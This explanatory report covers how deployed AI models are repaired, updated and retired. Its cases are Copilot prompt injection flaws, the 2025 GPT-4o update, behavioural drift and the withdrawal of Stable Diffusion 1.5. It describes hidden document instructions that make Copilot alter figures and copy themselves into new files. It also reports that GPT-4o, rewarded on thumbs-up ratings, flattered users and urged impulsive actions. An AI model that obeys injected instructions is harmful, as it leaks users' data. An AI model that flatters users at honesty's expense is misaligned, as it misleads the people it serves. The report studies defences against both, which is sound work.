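The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy told Microsoft in March 2026 that instructions hidden in a Word document could make Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the hidden instructions into the new file. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*, reports that neither of Microsoft's two fixes closed the flaw.

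At least six prompt injection flaws in Copilot became public in 2026. The count partly reflects attention, since Copilot has 30 million paid seats and security companies gain publicity by breaking it, so it doesn't show that Copilot became less safe. But it does suggest that closing attack routes one at a time has not yet eliminated them all.

### Filters and changed instructions

The quickest repairs filter the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. An input filter is usually a smaller model trained on examples of attacks and of ordinary text. It scores each incoming email or document, and the software keeps anything above a set threshold from reaching the main model. An output filter checks the reply for problems such as confidential data before it leaves the system.

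If a company receives 1,000 outside emails a day and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the assistant will overlook about ten genuine messages every day. Raising the filter's threshold reduces that number but lets more attacks through. An attacker who finds one wording that passes can send it to thousands of people.

Filters are popular because changing the model takes a long time. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined machine-learning systems with millions of users, with full access to their workings. Other code in these systems relied on the model's outputs following a familiar pattern. When engineers introduced a new model, some systems had to keep the old one running alongside it until enough new data had accumulated. Known security flaws in a model therefore often lasted a long time. Evtimov and colleagues found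 it faster to leave the model unchanged and surround it with defences that engineers could update whenever a new attack appeared.

They also found that the models used to screen inputs were brittle, and expected them to be vulnerable to the same kinds of trickery as the models they protected. They observed that even attackers who knew a system in detail seldom succeeded on the first try. A system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs therefore makes attacks harder. A host can do this well because it can see attempts against all its customers.

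Changing the instructions is even simpler. Whoever controls the prompt adds a sentence, such as one telling the model to treat retrieved emails as information and never as orders, and tests it on some old attacks. This takes minutes and costs almost nothing. But the new sentence enters the model in the same way as the attacker's text, so the model may still follow the attacker's text instead. The sentence may also change answers unrelated to the attack. For example, the assistant may not carry out the steps in a colleague's email when the user wants it to.

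### Further training

Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. Engineers collect inputs that triggered the bad behaviour and write or generate the answers they want. For each of many thousands of examples, the training program compares the model's output with the wanted answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make the words in that answer more likely. Engineers often add a second stage, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to produce answers more like the better one. They then test the result and release it.

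Retraining can make a model much harder to manipulate, even with wordings that were not among the training examples, at least if they are similar enough. It also has the widest side effects of any repair. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining for security can reduce performance on ordinary inputs, and OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 because of how it changed the model's general behaviour. Only the host or someone who holds the weights can retrain the model.

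LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to its layers. The developer can ship the matrices separately, but the user's software has to insert them in the right places.

### Small patches in front of the model

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to an ordinary software patch. Before a language model processes a text, it converts each fragment into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The patch is 50 such lists placed in front of the user's text. They don't correspond to real words, but are trained to make the model behave more safely.

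For Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800, or about 0.003% of the model's size. In the usual format, the patch takes up roughly 0.4 megabytes and the model about 13 gigabytes. The LoRA additions in the comparison were about 200 times as large as the patches.

To make a patch, the developer needs a reference model that already behaves better. The ideal patch would make the old model's probabilities for the next word match the reference model's as closely as possible, averaged over many prompts. Developers often can't see another model's probabilities, so Arif and colleagues approximate this in two steps:

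1. The reference model answers a set of prompts. Training adjusts the patch until the old model, with the patch in front, tends to produce the same answers word by word. The old model's weights stay frozen.
2. Each prompt is then paired with a safe answer from the reference model and an unsafe one from the old model. Training adjusts the patch to favour the safe answer. Arif and colleagues keep only pairs in which the difference is clear and the preferred answer is safe in its own right.

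Both steps were necessary because the first alone produced fluent text that was not much safer, and the second alone produced safer text that was less well written.

One experiment tested whether patches reduce toxic language in three open-weight models, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Aya-23. It used prompts known to provoke insults and threats, with 10% held back for testing. Each model wrote 25 answers to every test prompt, and an automatic rating service scored their toxicity. The experiment compared the original model, the original with the instruction "Generate safe responses", the patched model and the safer reference model.

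The added instruction helped only marginally. The patch substantially lowered the average score of the most toxic answers. Its fluency was close to the reference model's, and the answers remained as varied as before. A second experiment tested gender bias with 144 prompts about professions. The instruction again did little, while the patched model came close to the reference model.

These results make a good case for patches against general behaviors such as toxic language, but they are less relevant to EchoLeak. Arif and colleagues worked on three problems, including toxic language and harmful requests, and none involved instructions hidden in outside material. To build a patch against such instructions, a developer would need a reference model that reliably resists them, and none exists. The prompt they compared the patch with was also very short, so a more careful one might have narrowed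 the gap.

Customers who use a model through a company's servers can usually send only text, not embeddings, so the company would have to apply the patch. People who run an open-weight model can apply the patch themselves, but they can just as easily leave it off.

### Editing and unlearning

Direct editing is meant to change a single piece of knowledge in a model. Suppose a model names the wrong person as head of a company. Researchers first look for the layers that contribute most to that answer. They then calculate a small change to the weights in those layers, so that the model gives the new name but still answers a sample of unrelated questions as it did before. This does not require a long training run, and a single edit may take only minutes.

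Because facts are connected, the model may give the right name after the edit when asked directly but still describe the old head's career when asked about the company's leadership. Many edits to the same model can also add up and damage its general ability. Even without these problems, editing would be a poor fit for prompt injection, because there is no single wrong fact to replace and the attack relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which an assistant needs to be useful.

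Engineers use unlearning to try to remove a whole subject from a model, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. They prepare one set of texts that the model should forget and another that it should keep. They then train the model to become worse at predicting the first set while maintaining its performance on the second. The aim is for the model to behave as if it had never seen the unwanted texts, at a much lower cost than retraining it from scratch without them.

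It is hard to tell whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model or only stopped the model from showing it. An unlearned model may fail every direct question about a subject but recover the knowledge after a little further training, or after someone compresses its weights to run on cheaper chips. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further. Copies from before the repair also stay in circulation, as happened with the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5.

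### Limits on what the system can reach

All these repairs try to make the model behave correctly, while access limits are meant to protect data even when it doesn't. The software developer Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as another case of what he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. This kind of data theft needs all three, so removing any one prevents it even if the model is completely fooled.

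An operator starts by listing everything the assistant can read and every action it can take. The operator then removes whatever the job does not need and requires a person's approval before any remaining risky action. Ordinary software must enforce these limits, because an attacker can manipulate the model into ignoring them if enforcement is left to the model.

Copilot's customers can do some of this themselves. SOC Prime describes settings that stop Copilot from processing emails from outside the company or reading emails labelled as sensitive. These settings make Copilot less useful. For example, it can't summarise a negotiation with a client if it can't read the client's emails. Software limits can also have flaws. AIAIAI.FYI reports that in at least one of Cato's findings, a documented block on outgoing traffic failed.

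The table gives rough costs and times for each repair, apart from the time needed to find the cause:

| Repair | Cost and speed | Who can apply it | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Low to moderate; hours to days, plus a short delay on every request | Host, integrator or deployer | Harmless messages that resemble attacks |
| Changed instructions | Almost nothing; minutes | Whoever controls the prompt | Unrelated answers |
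| Further training | High; days to months with testing | Host, or anyone with the weights | Any behaviour, including abilities nobody tested |
| Small added parameter sets | Low to moderate; hours to days | Host, or anyone with the weights | Fluency; the patch may stop working if the weights change |
| Direct editing | Low; minutes to hours | Host, or anyone with the weights | Related facts, and general ability after many edits |
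| Unlearning | Moderate; hours to days | Host, or anyone with the weights | Knowledge close to the removed subject |
| Access limits | Minutes for a setting, months for a redesign | Host, integrator or the deployer's administrators | Features that need the blocked data or action |

For EchoLeak, the deployer could use only the first, second and last of these, and only as far as Microsoft offered the settings.

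### Repairs that fix one thing and break another

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* tested how well AI coding agents repair vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only through the output of a model in the software. Five researchers picked out 41 such vulnerabilities from 2,888 recorded in AI projects. In 20 of them, the program ran code the model had written. In others, it ran the model's database queries, let the model choose an action, or displayed the model's output unsafely. The researchers compared these with 75 flaws in similar projects that an attacker could exploit without the model.

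The design is stricter than replaying the original attack once. For each flaw, the researchers wrote several versions of the attack and a set of tests of normal use, and they counted a repair only if it blocked every version and passed every test. Five repair agents, each run with four different models, attempted each repair once, although two of the agents could handle only Python projects.

On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws, compared with 36.6% of the other 75. The best combination repaired 22 of the 41, and the worst repaired three. Flaws in how a program displays the model's output were especially hard to repair. Fifteen combinations repaired none of them, though there were only four such flaws.

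The agents made 772 attempts to repair the 41 flaws, and 571 failed. In 219 of the failures, the program still worked normally but at least one version of the attack got through. In another 120, the repair stopped the attacks but broke a legitimate function. Most of the others didn't produce a working program or failed both kinds of test.

Either kind of test would have been misleading on its own. The researchers would have accepted 420 repairs if they had checked only normal use, and more than half of those left the program open to attack. Checking only the attacks would have led them to accept 321, more than a third of which broke a feature.

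One failed repair was for LlamaIndex, a toolkit that can let a model write database queries. A malicious query could create files on the machine. The agent's repair blocked queries containing dangerous words, including harmless queries that happened to use a word such as "attach". The project's developers had instead set an access limit in the database that blocked the dangerous action itself, however the query was worded.

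The comparison has some weaknesses. The gap between the two groups of flaws shrank when the researchers adjusted for programming language, severity, year and agent together, so those differences may explain part of it. Stronger models have also appeared since the study and would probably repair more. The study measured repairs to the code around a model. Its tests replayed fixed malicious outputs instead of running a live model, so they could not show whether any model had become harder to fool.

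### What would show that a model has been patched

A model needs much more testing than ordinary software, because an attack that fails once can succeed the next time or when it is reworded.

Repeated testing can only put an upper limit on an attack's success rate. If an attack fails in all *n* independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 failures in a row rule out only rates above 1%. An attacker who can email 10,000 people might be satisfied with a rate of one in 10,000, and ruling that out would take about 30,000 consecutive failures.

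Even then, the result applies only to the attacks tested, and real attackers adapt. Evtimov and colleagues point out that defences with high scores on fixed tests repeatedly failed against people who knew how the defences worked. The testers therefore need to know about the repair and have time to look for ways around it. They also need to compare the old and new versions on ordinary tasks, question by question. For an open-weight model, they should repeat the attacks after further training and after compression to see whether the removed behaviour returns.

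A model that passed all these tests would be harder to attack, but the tests could not prove that it would resist every wording of an attack. Security teams can test the whole system more conclusively by replacing the model with a stand-in that always does what the attacker wants, much as the repair study replayed malicious outputs, and checking whether private data can still get out. If the surrounding software blocks every route they have listed, that result holds however the attacker words the next email. Only Microsoft can run this test on Copilot, because customers cannot replace the model or see which version they are using.

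## GPT-4o: changing a model that others depend on

Microsoft could repair Copilot for every customer at once because it hosts the service. A host can also make a model worse for everyone, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had put the model into ChatGPT in May 2024 and also sold it to other companies through an API, an interface that their programs can call. The update made GPT-4o flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI reversed the change within days. OpenAI has since removed the model from ChatGPT and plans to shut down two dated versions in the API on 14 January 2027.

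### The April 2025 update

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times in its first year, each time through further training. In the last stage of that training, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves.

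OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of its users. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said only that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

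Automated tests of the updated model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk. Some of the experts who chat with each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed those impressions against the good test results and the positive user response, and launched the update.

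The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to score well on those same ratings. Such a model would probably do well in the trial whether or not its answers were good for people.

OpenAI started rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. OpenAI itself said the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

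### The rollback and OpenAI's promises

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. That took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI could do this because it had kept the earlier version. ChatGPT's users could only wait.

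OpenAI then promised to change how it releases models:

- It would treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (invented facts) as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements look good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to what expert testers notice.
- It would let volunteers try some updates before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

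Outsiders can check the last promise by reading the release notes. The others depend on decisions inside the company.

### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, as Willison noted at the time. Users who valued the old model's tone protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, assured users they would get ample notice before any future retirement.

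OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the removal on 29 January. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that is a share of all users, it understates demand, because people on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI also wrote that subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that newer models now offered the warmth they had missed.

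Organisations on business and education plans had longer. They kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with its own instructions, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI then moved those custom GPTs to newer models automatically. It has given more notice for some later removals. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave 90 days' notice for the o3 model in May 2026, but only 30 for GPT-4.5.

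Developers who use the API choose a model by name. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at a newer version. A snapshot has a fixed name, often with a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The GPT-4o snapshots stayed available when OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, so a company that had built a product on one could keep using it. The separate chat model chatgpt-4o-latest did not last as long. OpenAI's *Deprecations* announced on 18 November 2025 that it would be removed on 17 February 2026.

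On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave 92 days' notice that it would shut down two GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. On the same page of its documentation, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. It gives no reason there for the shorter period. In a thread title on the OpenAI Developer Forum, a user complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

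### What a new model breaks in a product

A developer who builds on a hosted model fits the rest of the system to how the model behaves. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a prompt as a specification of behaviour that a new model may interpret differently, for example by following some instructions more strictly or applying safety rules more aggressively. A business chatbot may also call a model several times to answer one question, with separate calls to check that the question is safe, work out what the customer wants, rewrite the question as a search, and draft and format the answer. The developer has to retest each step when the model changes.

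When a model changes, output formats often break first. Suppose the insurer's chatbot prompts the model for a customer's policy number and claim date in JSON for another program to read. If the new model adds a friendly sentence before the JSON, the program can't read the reply, even though its facts are correct. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found such changes in a small manual comparison of Anthropic's Claude models. One version wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data.

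Filters have thresholds that someone chose by looking at the old model's replies. The insurer might block any reply with a risk score above 0.8 because the old model's harmless replies nearly always scored lower. If the new model quotes policy exclusions at greater length and its harmless replies score above 0.8, the filter will start blocking good answers. Similarly, an automatic test that accepts any reply worded closely enough to an approved answer may reject a correct reply in the new model's style, but loosening the test may let wrong answers through.

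Customers who have trained a hosted model further on their own data lose more, because OpenAI shuts down these fine-tuned versions together with the base model. They then have to start again with a different model.

### A regression test, worked through

A developer can find such problems before customers do by asking the old and new models the same set of questions and comparing the results question by question. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, did this for three successive OpenAI models, changing only the model's name in each request. Their results for 500 graduate-level questions can stand in for an insurer's test set. Suppose the insurer wants to move its chatbot from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

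Average accuracy rises from 63.4% to 65.7%, but some answers get worse. When Xu and Wu compared one answer per question from each model, 27 questions went from wrong to right and 20 went from right to wrong, a change known as a negative flip.

Some of those 20 are chance, however, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Xu and Wu therefore asked each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically significant and amounted to at least 20 percentage points. A fall from 45 right answers out of 50 to 30 would count, for example. The 500 questions then divided like this:

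| Result with GPT-5.5 | Questions |
|---|---|
| Reliably better | 41 |
| Reliably worse | 25 |
| Practically the same | 385 |
| Unclear | 49 |

The insurer would now read the 25 questions whose answers got worse. A wrong answer about whether a policy covers floods could lead to a lawsuit, while an error about office hours would annoy a few people. Rewriting the prompt might correct some answers, but the insurer would then have to run all 500 questions again, because the new prompt could make other answers worse.

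Asking each question once is a much less reliable way to find regressions than asking it 50 times. In Xu and Wu's nine comparisons, which covered three changes of model and three sets of questions, single answers went from right to wrong 175 times, but only 87 of these were reliable regressions. In eight of the others, the new model was reliably better at the question. The single answers also missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions. But getting 50 answers to each of 500 questions from two models takes 50,000 requests, so a small company might repeat only the questions where an error would be expensive.

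The insurer's own rate would probably be lower than 25 in 500, because Xu and Wu chose question sets on which the models were neither nearly perfect nor hopeless, and most business chatbots also receive many easy questions.

Whether a change counts as a regression can depend on how the output is used. In Xu and Wu's test of instruction following, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice such differences, but they could break a program that needs the exact format.

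A fixed test set also goes out of date as customers ask new things, so *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a second, fresh set. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which two versions produce different kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining or referring the customer to a person. Suppose that, out of 500 requests, the new version refers 12 that the old one answered and answers eight that the old one referred. Referrals rise by only four, but the drift is 20 out of 500, or 4%. The measure does not detect a wrong answer that replaces a right one, so the insurer would still need to check the answers for accuracy.

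*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint compared candidate models for a question-answering service with 5.3 million interactions a month. Verint compared the models on correctness, style and when they refused to answer. Marking answers by hand is slow and automatic marking makes mistakes, so people judged a limited number of answers, and Verint used a statistical model to correct the automatic scores based on those judgements.

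OpenAI advises customers to compare the old and new models on representative requests before they switch. It has scheduled Evals, its own tool for such tests, to close on 30 November 2026, and has directed users to another tool, Promptfoo.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known case of behavioural drift, a change in how a hosted model behaves over time, dates from 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version.

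The first version of the study used only prime numbers. GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of them in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that this test could not distinguish a model that works out the answer from one that always says "prime". The article tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". It argued that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost an ability.

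Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own and got the figures of 84% and 51%. On this balanced set, always giving the same answer scores 50%. The June result supports the critics, since that version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite.

The March score of 84% is harder to explain as guessing. The choice of composite numbers probably accounts for the disagreement. The critics used products of two primes with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that detects these factors and labels everything else prime would do well on Chen's numbers and badly on the critics'. The March version may have done this, and the June version no longer did. The June version also did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and the average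 answer shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June.

A programming test in the same study is closer to what breaks in products. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of 50 easy problems and sent its replies unedited to a website that runs and marks code. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With those marks removed, the June version passed 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version. GPT-4 had become better at writing code, but a product that ran its replies directly would have failed on nine in ten of these problems.

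Chen and colleagues got both versions from OpenAI's API, where developers could choose between them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the prime-number results as an example of the versioning gap and mistakenly say that users had no earlier version to return to. AI as Normal Technology instead criticized OpenAI for keeping such snapshots for only a few months.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Choosing a snapshot helps only if the provider offers one and doesn't change it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine used model names with versions or dates, but only five documented a name that customers could pin, and only two published a list of which snapshot each alias pointed to. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times.

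A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its API name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using an API name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

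Even a pinned model's behaviour may change. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a pinned Claude model's answers had changed since June. One measure of its behaviour had halved, while a related one had stayed the same. Even at the highest effort setting, the model produced only about 80% as much reasoning text as before. Anthropic may have kept its promise, because the change could have come from the software that a host runs around the weights, which customers cannot pin to a fixed version.

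Single observations are weak evidence of such changes. *Test Before You Deploy* reports that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that Anthropic had changed its infrastructure. Ordinary variation between answers could explain the difference just as well. Tools that identify which model is answering don't settle the matter either. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that they average out the variation within a model, where this kind of drift would show.

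*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much more sensitive check. It sends the model the letter "x" and asks for one token, a fragment of text. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the check averages them over several replies and tests whether the averages have changed by more than chance would explain. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of further training.

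The check ran every hour for more than four months on 189 model endpoints from ten hosting companies. It found nine apparent changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks, which runs other developers' models, and two across four at Microsoft's Azure. The check doesn't show whether the host replaced the weights, the chips or the software, or whether the answers got worse. It works only on the roughly 23% of endpoints that return probabilities. But it costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, so a deployer could run it constantly and repeat the expensive regression test only when it detects a change.

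### Notice periods and version guarantees

The three largest American providers promise different things. The table combines OpenAI's own policy with the terms that Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, and Abraham and Bucknall collected from the others:

| Provider | Minimum notice of shutdown | What a model's name guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | Snapshots have dated names |
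| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models, plus a date before which each current model will not retire | The weights and configuration behind a model ID stay the same; aliases move to newer versions |
| Google | An earliest shutdown date for generally available models; 2 weeks for previews | The auto-updated alias moves to the latest stable version |

OpenAI's promised notice period looks the most generous, but it gave only about half that notice for the GPT-4o snapshots. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, which gave customers more time but made the date harder to plan around. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, but this doesn't mean customers can keep using them. OpenAI sells some customers dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

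A customer who uses a model through another company may get less notice than any of these. GitHub announced on 7 May that it would remove GPT-4.1 from its programming assistant Copilot on 1 June, 25 days later (*Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1*, 2026). OpenAI is keeping the model in its own API until January 2027.

### How developers respond to notice

Kim searched GitHub for changes that moved software off retired models, and matched 5,139 of them to announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For models that had already shut down, an estimated 82% of the genuine changes came after the shutdown date. Two people who read a sample of these late changes classed 40% as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned work with no mention of a fault. The search terms included an error message that appears when a model is missing, which may have turned up more late repairs than early moves.

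Kim argues that longer notice leads developers to move in time. After OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building assistants, only 13% of the changes came late. When Anthropic retired models with 60 to 76 days' notice, 79% to 97% of the changes came late. The evidence for six months' notice is much less clear, because 59% to 97% of the changes came late for OpenAI models with about that much notice. Much of the case for long notice therefore depends on the Assistants API, which may be unusual because developers had to rewrite code to leave it and so had more reason to plan ahead.

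Software that reached its models through a gateway such as LiteLLM needed smaller changes than other software of similar complexity, but its developers were hardly better at making them on time. In 94% of cases the developer had written the model's name directly into the program. Most replacements changed only a few lines, and fewer than one in 20 of the developers' notes on them mentioned a test set.

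Some products failed without anyone noticing, because their code turned the error from the missing model into something that looked like a normal reply. For example, an app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Kim recommends an automatic check that compares the model names in a program with the providers' retirement lists and blocks the program's release if a shutdown is near. OpenAI's API can now supply a model's shutdown date, so a running product could make the same check every night.

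## Stable Diffusion 1.5: withdrawing a model that has been copied

OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it ran the model on its own servers. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, is an open-weight model, so its developers have no control over the copies other people hold. In December 2023, researchers reported that the dataset used to train it contained links to child sexual abuse imagery, and they called on companies to withdraw unsafe models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The publisher took its own copy offline in August 2024. By early September, another account on the same website was offering the same model.

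### The dataset and its repair

The non-profit research organisation LAION compiled LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with the text that accompanied each image. The list contains no images, so anyone training a model on it downloads them from the linked addresses.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the Stanford Internet Observatory's search of the list for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers mainly compared hashes, short codes computed from an image, with those of abuse images that child protection organisations had already identified, so they did not have to view the images. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that they examined more than 32 million entries and confirmed 1,008 images as CSAM, probably "a significant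 undercount".

LAION (2023) took the dataset offline on 19 December and later urged everyone who held a copy to delete or clean it. It also complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists one day before publication. The complaint seems fair. Stanford had reported the image addresses to child protection organisations, but LAION could have withdrawn the dataset sooner if it had known, much as software maintainers can prepare a fix during an embargo.

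On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. Child protection groups in Britain and Canada had supplied about 16 million hashes, and LAION compared these and Thiel's hashes with those it had computed for the whole dataset in 2023. It found 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008, and removed them without opening any links.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. That limit covers only images that the organisations had already identified, so Stanford could still be right that the true number was higher.

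Holders of the old list can also repair it by comparing it with LAION's new list and deleting every entry missing from the new one. LAION had removed about 65 million entries as a precaution, so the comparison does not reveal which 2,236 matched known abuse images. Nobody can check how many holders have repaired their copies.

### What the repair did not reach

Cleaning a dataset does not change a model already trained on the old version. Thiel praised LAION's work and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". According to a Forbes article in the AI Incident Database, the Stanford report had called for withdrawing models built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards.

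Nobody seems to have established how many of the abuse images the model was trained on. Its developers used mainly the English-language part of LAION's data and smaller selections from it. When LAION checked Thiel's hashes, it found 1,714 matches in the whole dataset, 788 of them in the English part.

In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child protection group Thorn attributes the model's unusually high risk partly to the illegal images and partly to the mixture of sexually explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children in the training data. Retraining the model without the 2,236 links would therefore probably not have made it safe.

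### Runway's removal and the copies that remained

IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the AI company Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI. Runway's copy stayed on the model hub Hugging Face for eight months after the Stanford report. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset.

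ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models and code that it had not actively maintained. A few days earlier, researcher David Evan Harris had asked the company why the model was still accessible. Whatever the real reason, users could not learn from Runway's statement that anything was wrong with the model.

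Copies soon replaced the original. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file identical to Runway's, and the group says it preserves the file for purposes such as testing old models. Another community account had a copy online by 7 September. According to Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, that copy was downloaded 3.77 million times in a month in spring 2025, but the monthly figure had fallen to 2.36 million by November. The number of people using it is probably much smaller, since automated systems often download the same model repeatedly.

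The removal broke some software. A month later, CaioXapelaum (2024), in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*, proposed new sample code for a ByteDance model built on Stable Diffusion. In July 2025, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked Hugging Face for access to the missing model, apparently thinking a licence setting was at fault. Another user explained that the page was gone and recommended a copy.

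Both of these users could get their software working again without learning about the abuse imagery. An August 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* warns that LAION-5B contains adult material but does not mention Stanford's findings.

### How one model becomes many

The model card and the pages of later versions show part of the family:

- Version 1.1, trained on LAION's images
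  - Version 1.2, trained further from 1.1
    - Versions 1.3 and 1.4, each trained further from 1.2
    - Version 1.5, also trained further from 1.2
      - A model for inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture
      - A conversion for Apple's software, Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*
      - A compressed version for Intel's software, OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*
      - The community copy
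        - A conversion for a software library called Lucid, in Hugging Face's *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*

The full family is much larger: Comfy-Org's page alone lists 1,098 fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning the model to draw landscapes leaves most of what it learned from LAION's images in place. A merged model can inherit a defect from any of the models it combines. Compression stores the same weights with less precision, which saves memory but removes little of what the model learned.

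Tracing the defect into later models would require a list of every model trained on LAION-5B and a list of every model derived from those. Neither list exists, which is an example of the traceability gap that Cesarano and Monperrus describe. On Hugging Face, uploaders can tag a model with its parent, but they may omit the tag or name only one parent of a merged model.

A hub can find exact copies of a model by comparing file hashes, even if someone has renamed the files. But compressing a model or training it for one more step changes its hash completely. Researchers have started to infer how models are related from their weights, which could help with models that have no tags.

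### How models on Hugging Face are maintained

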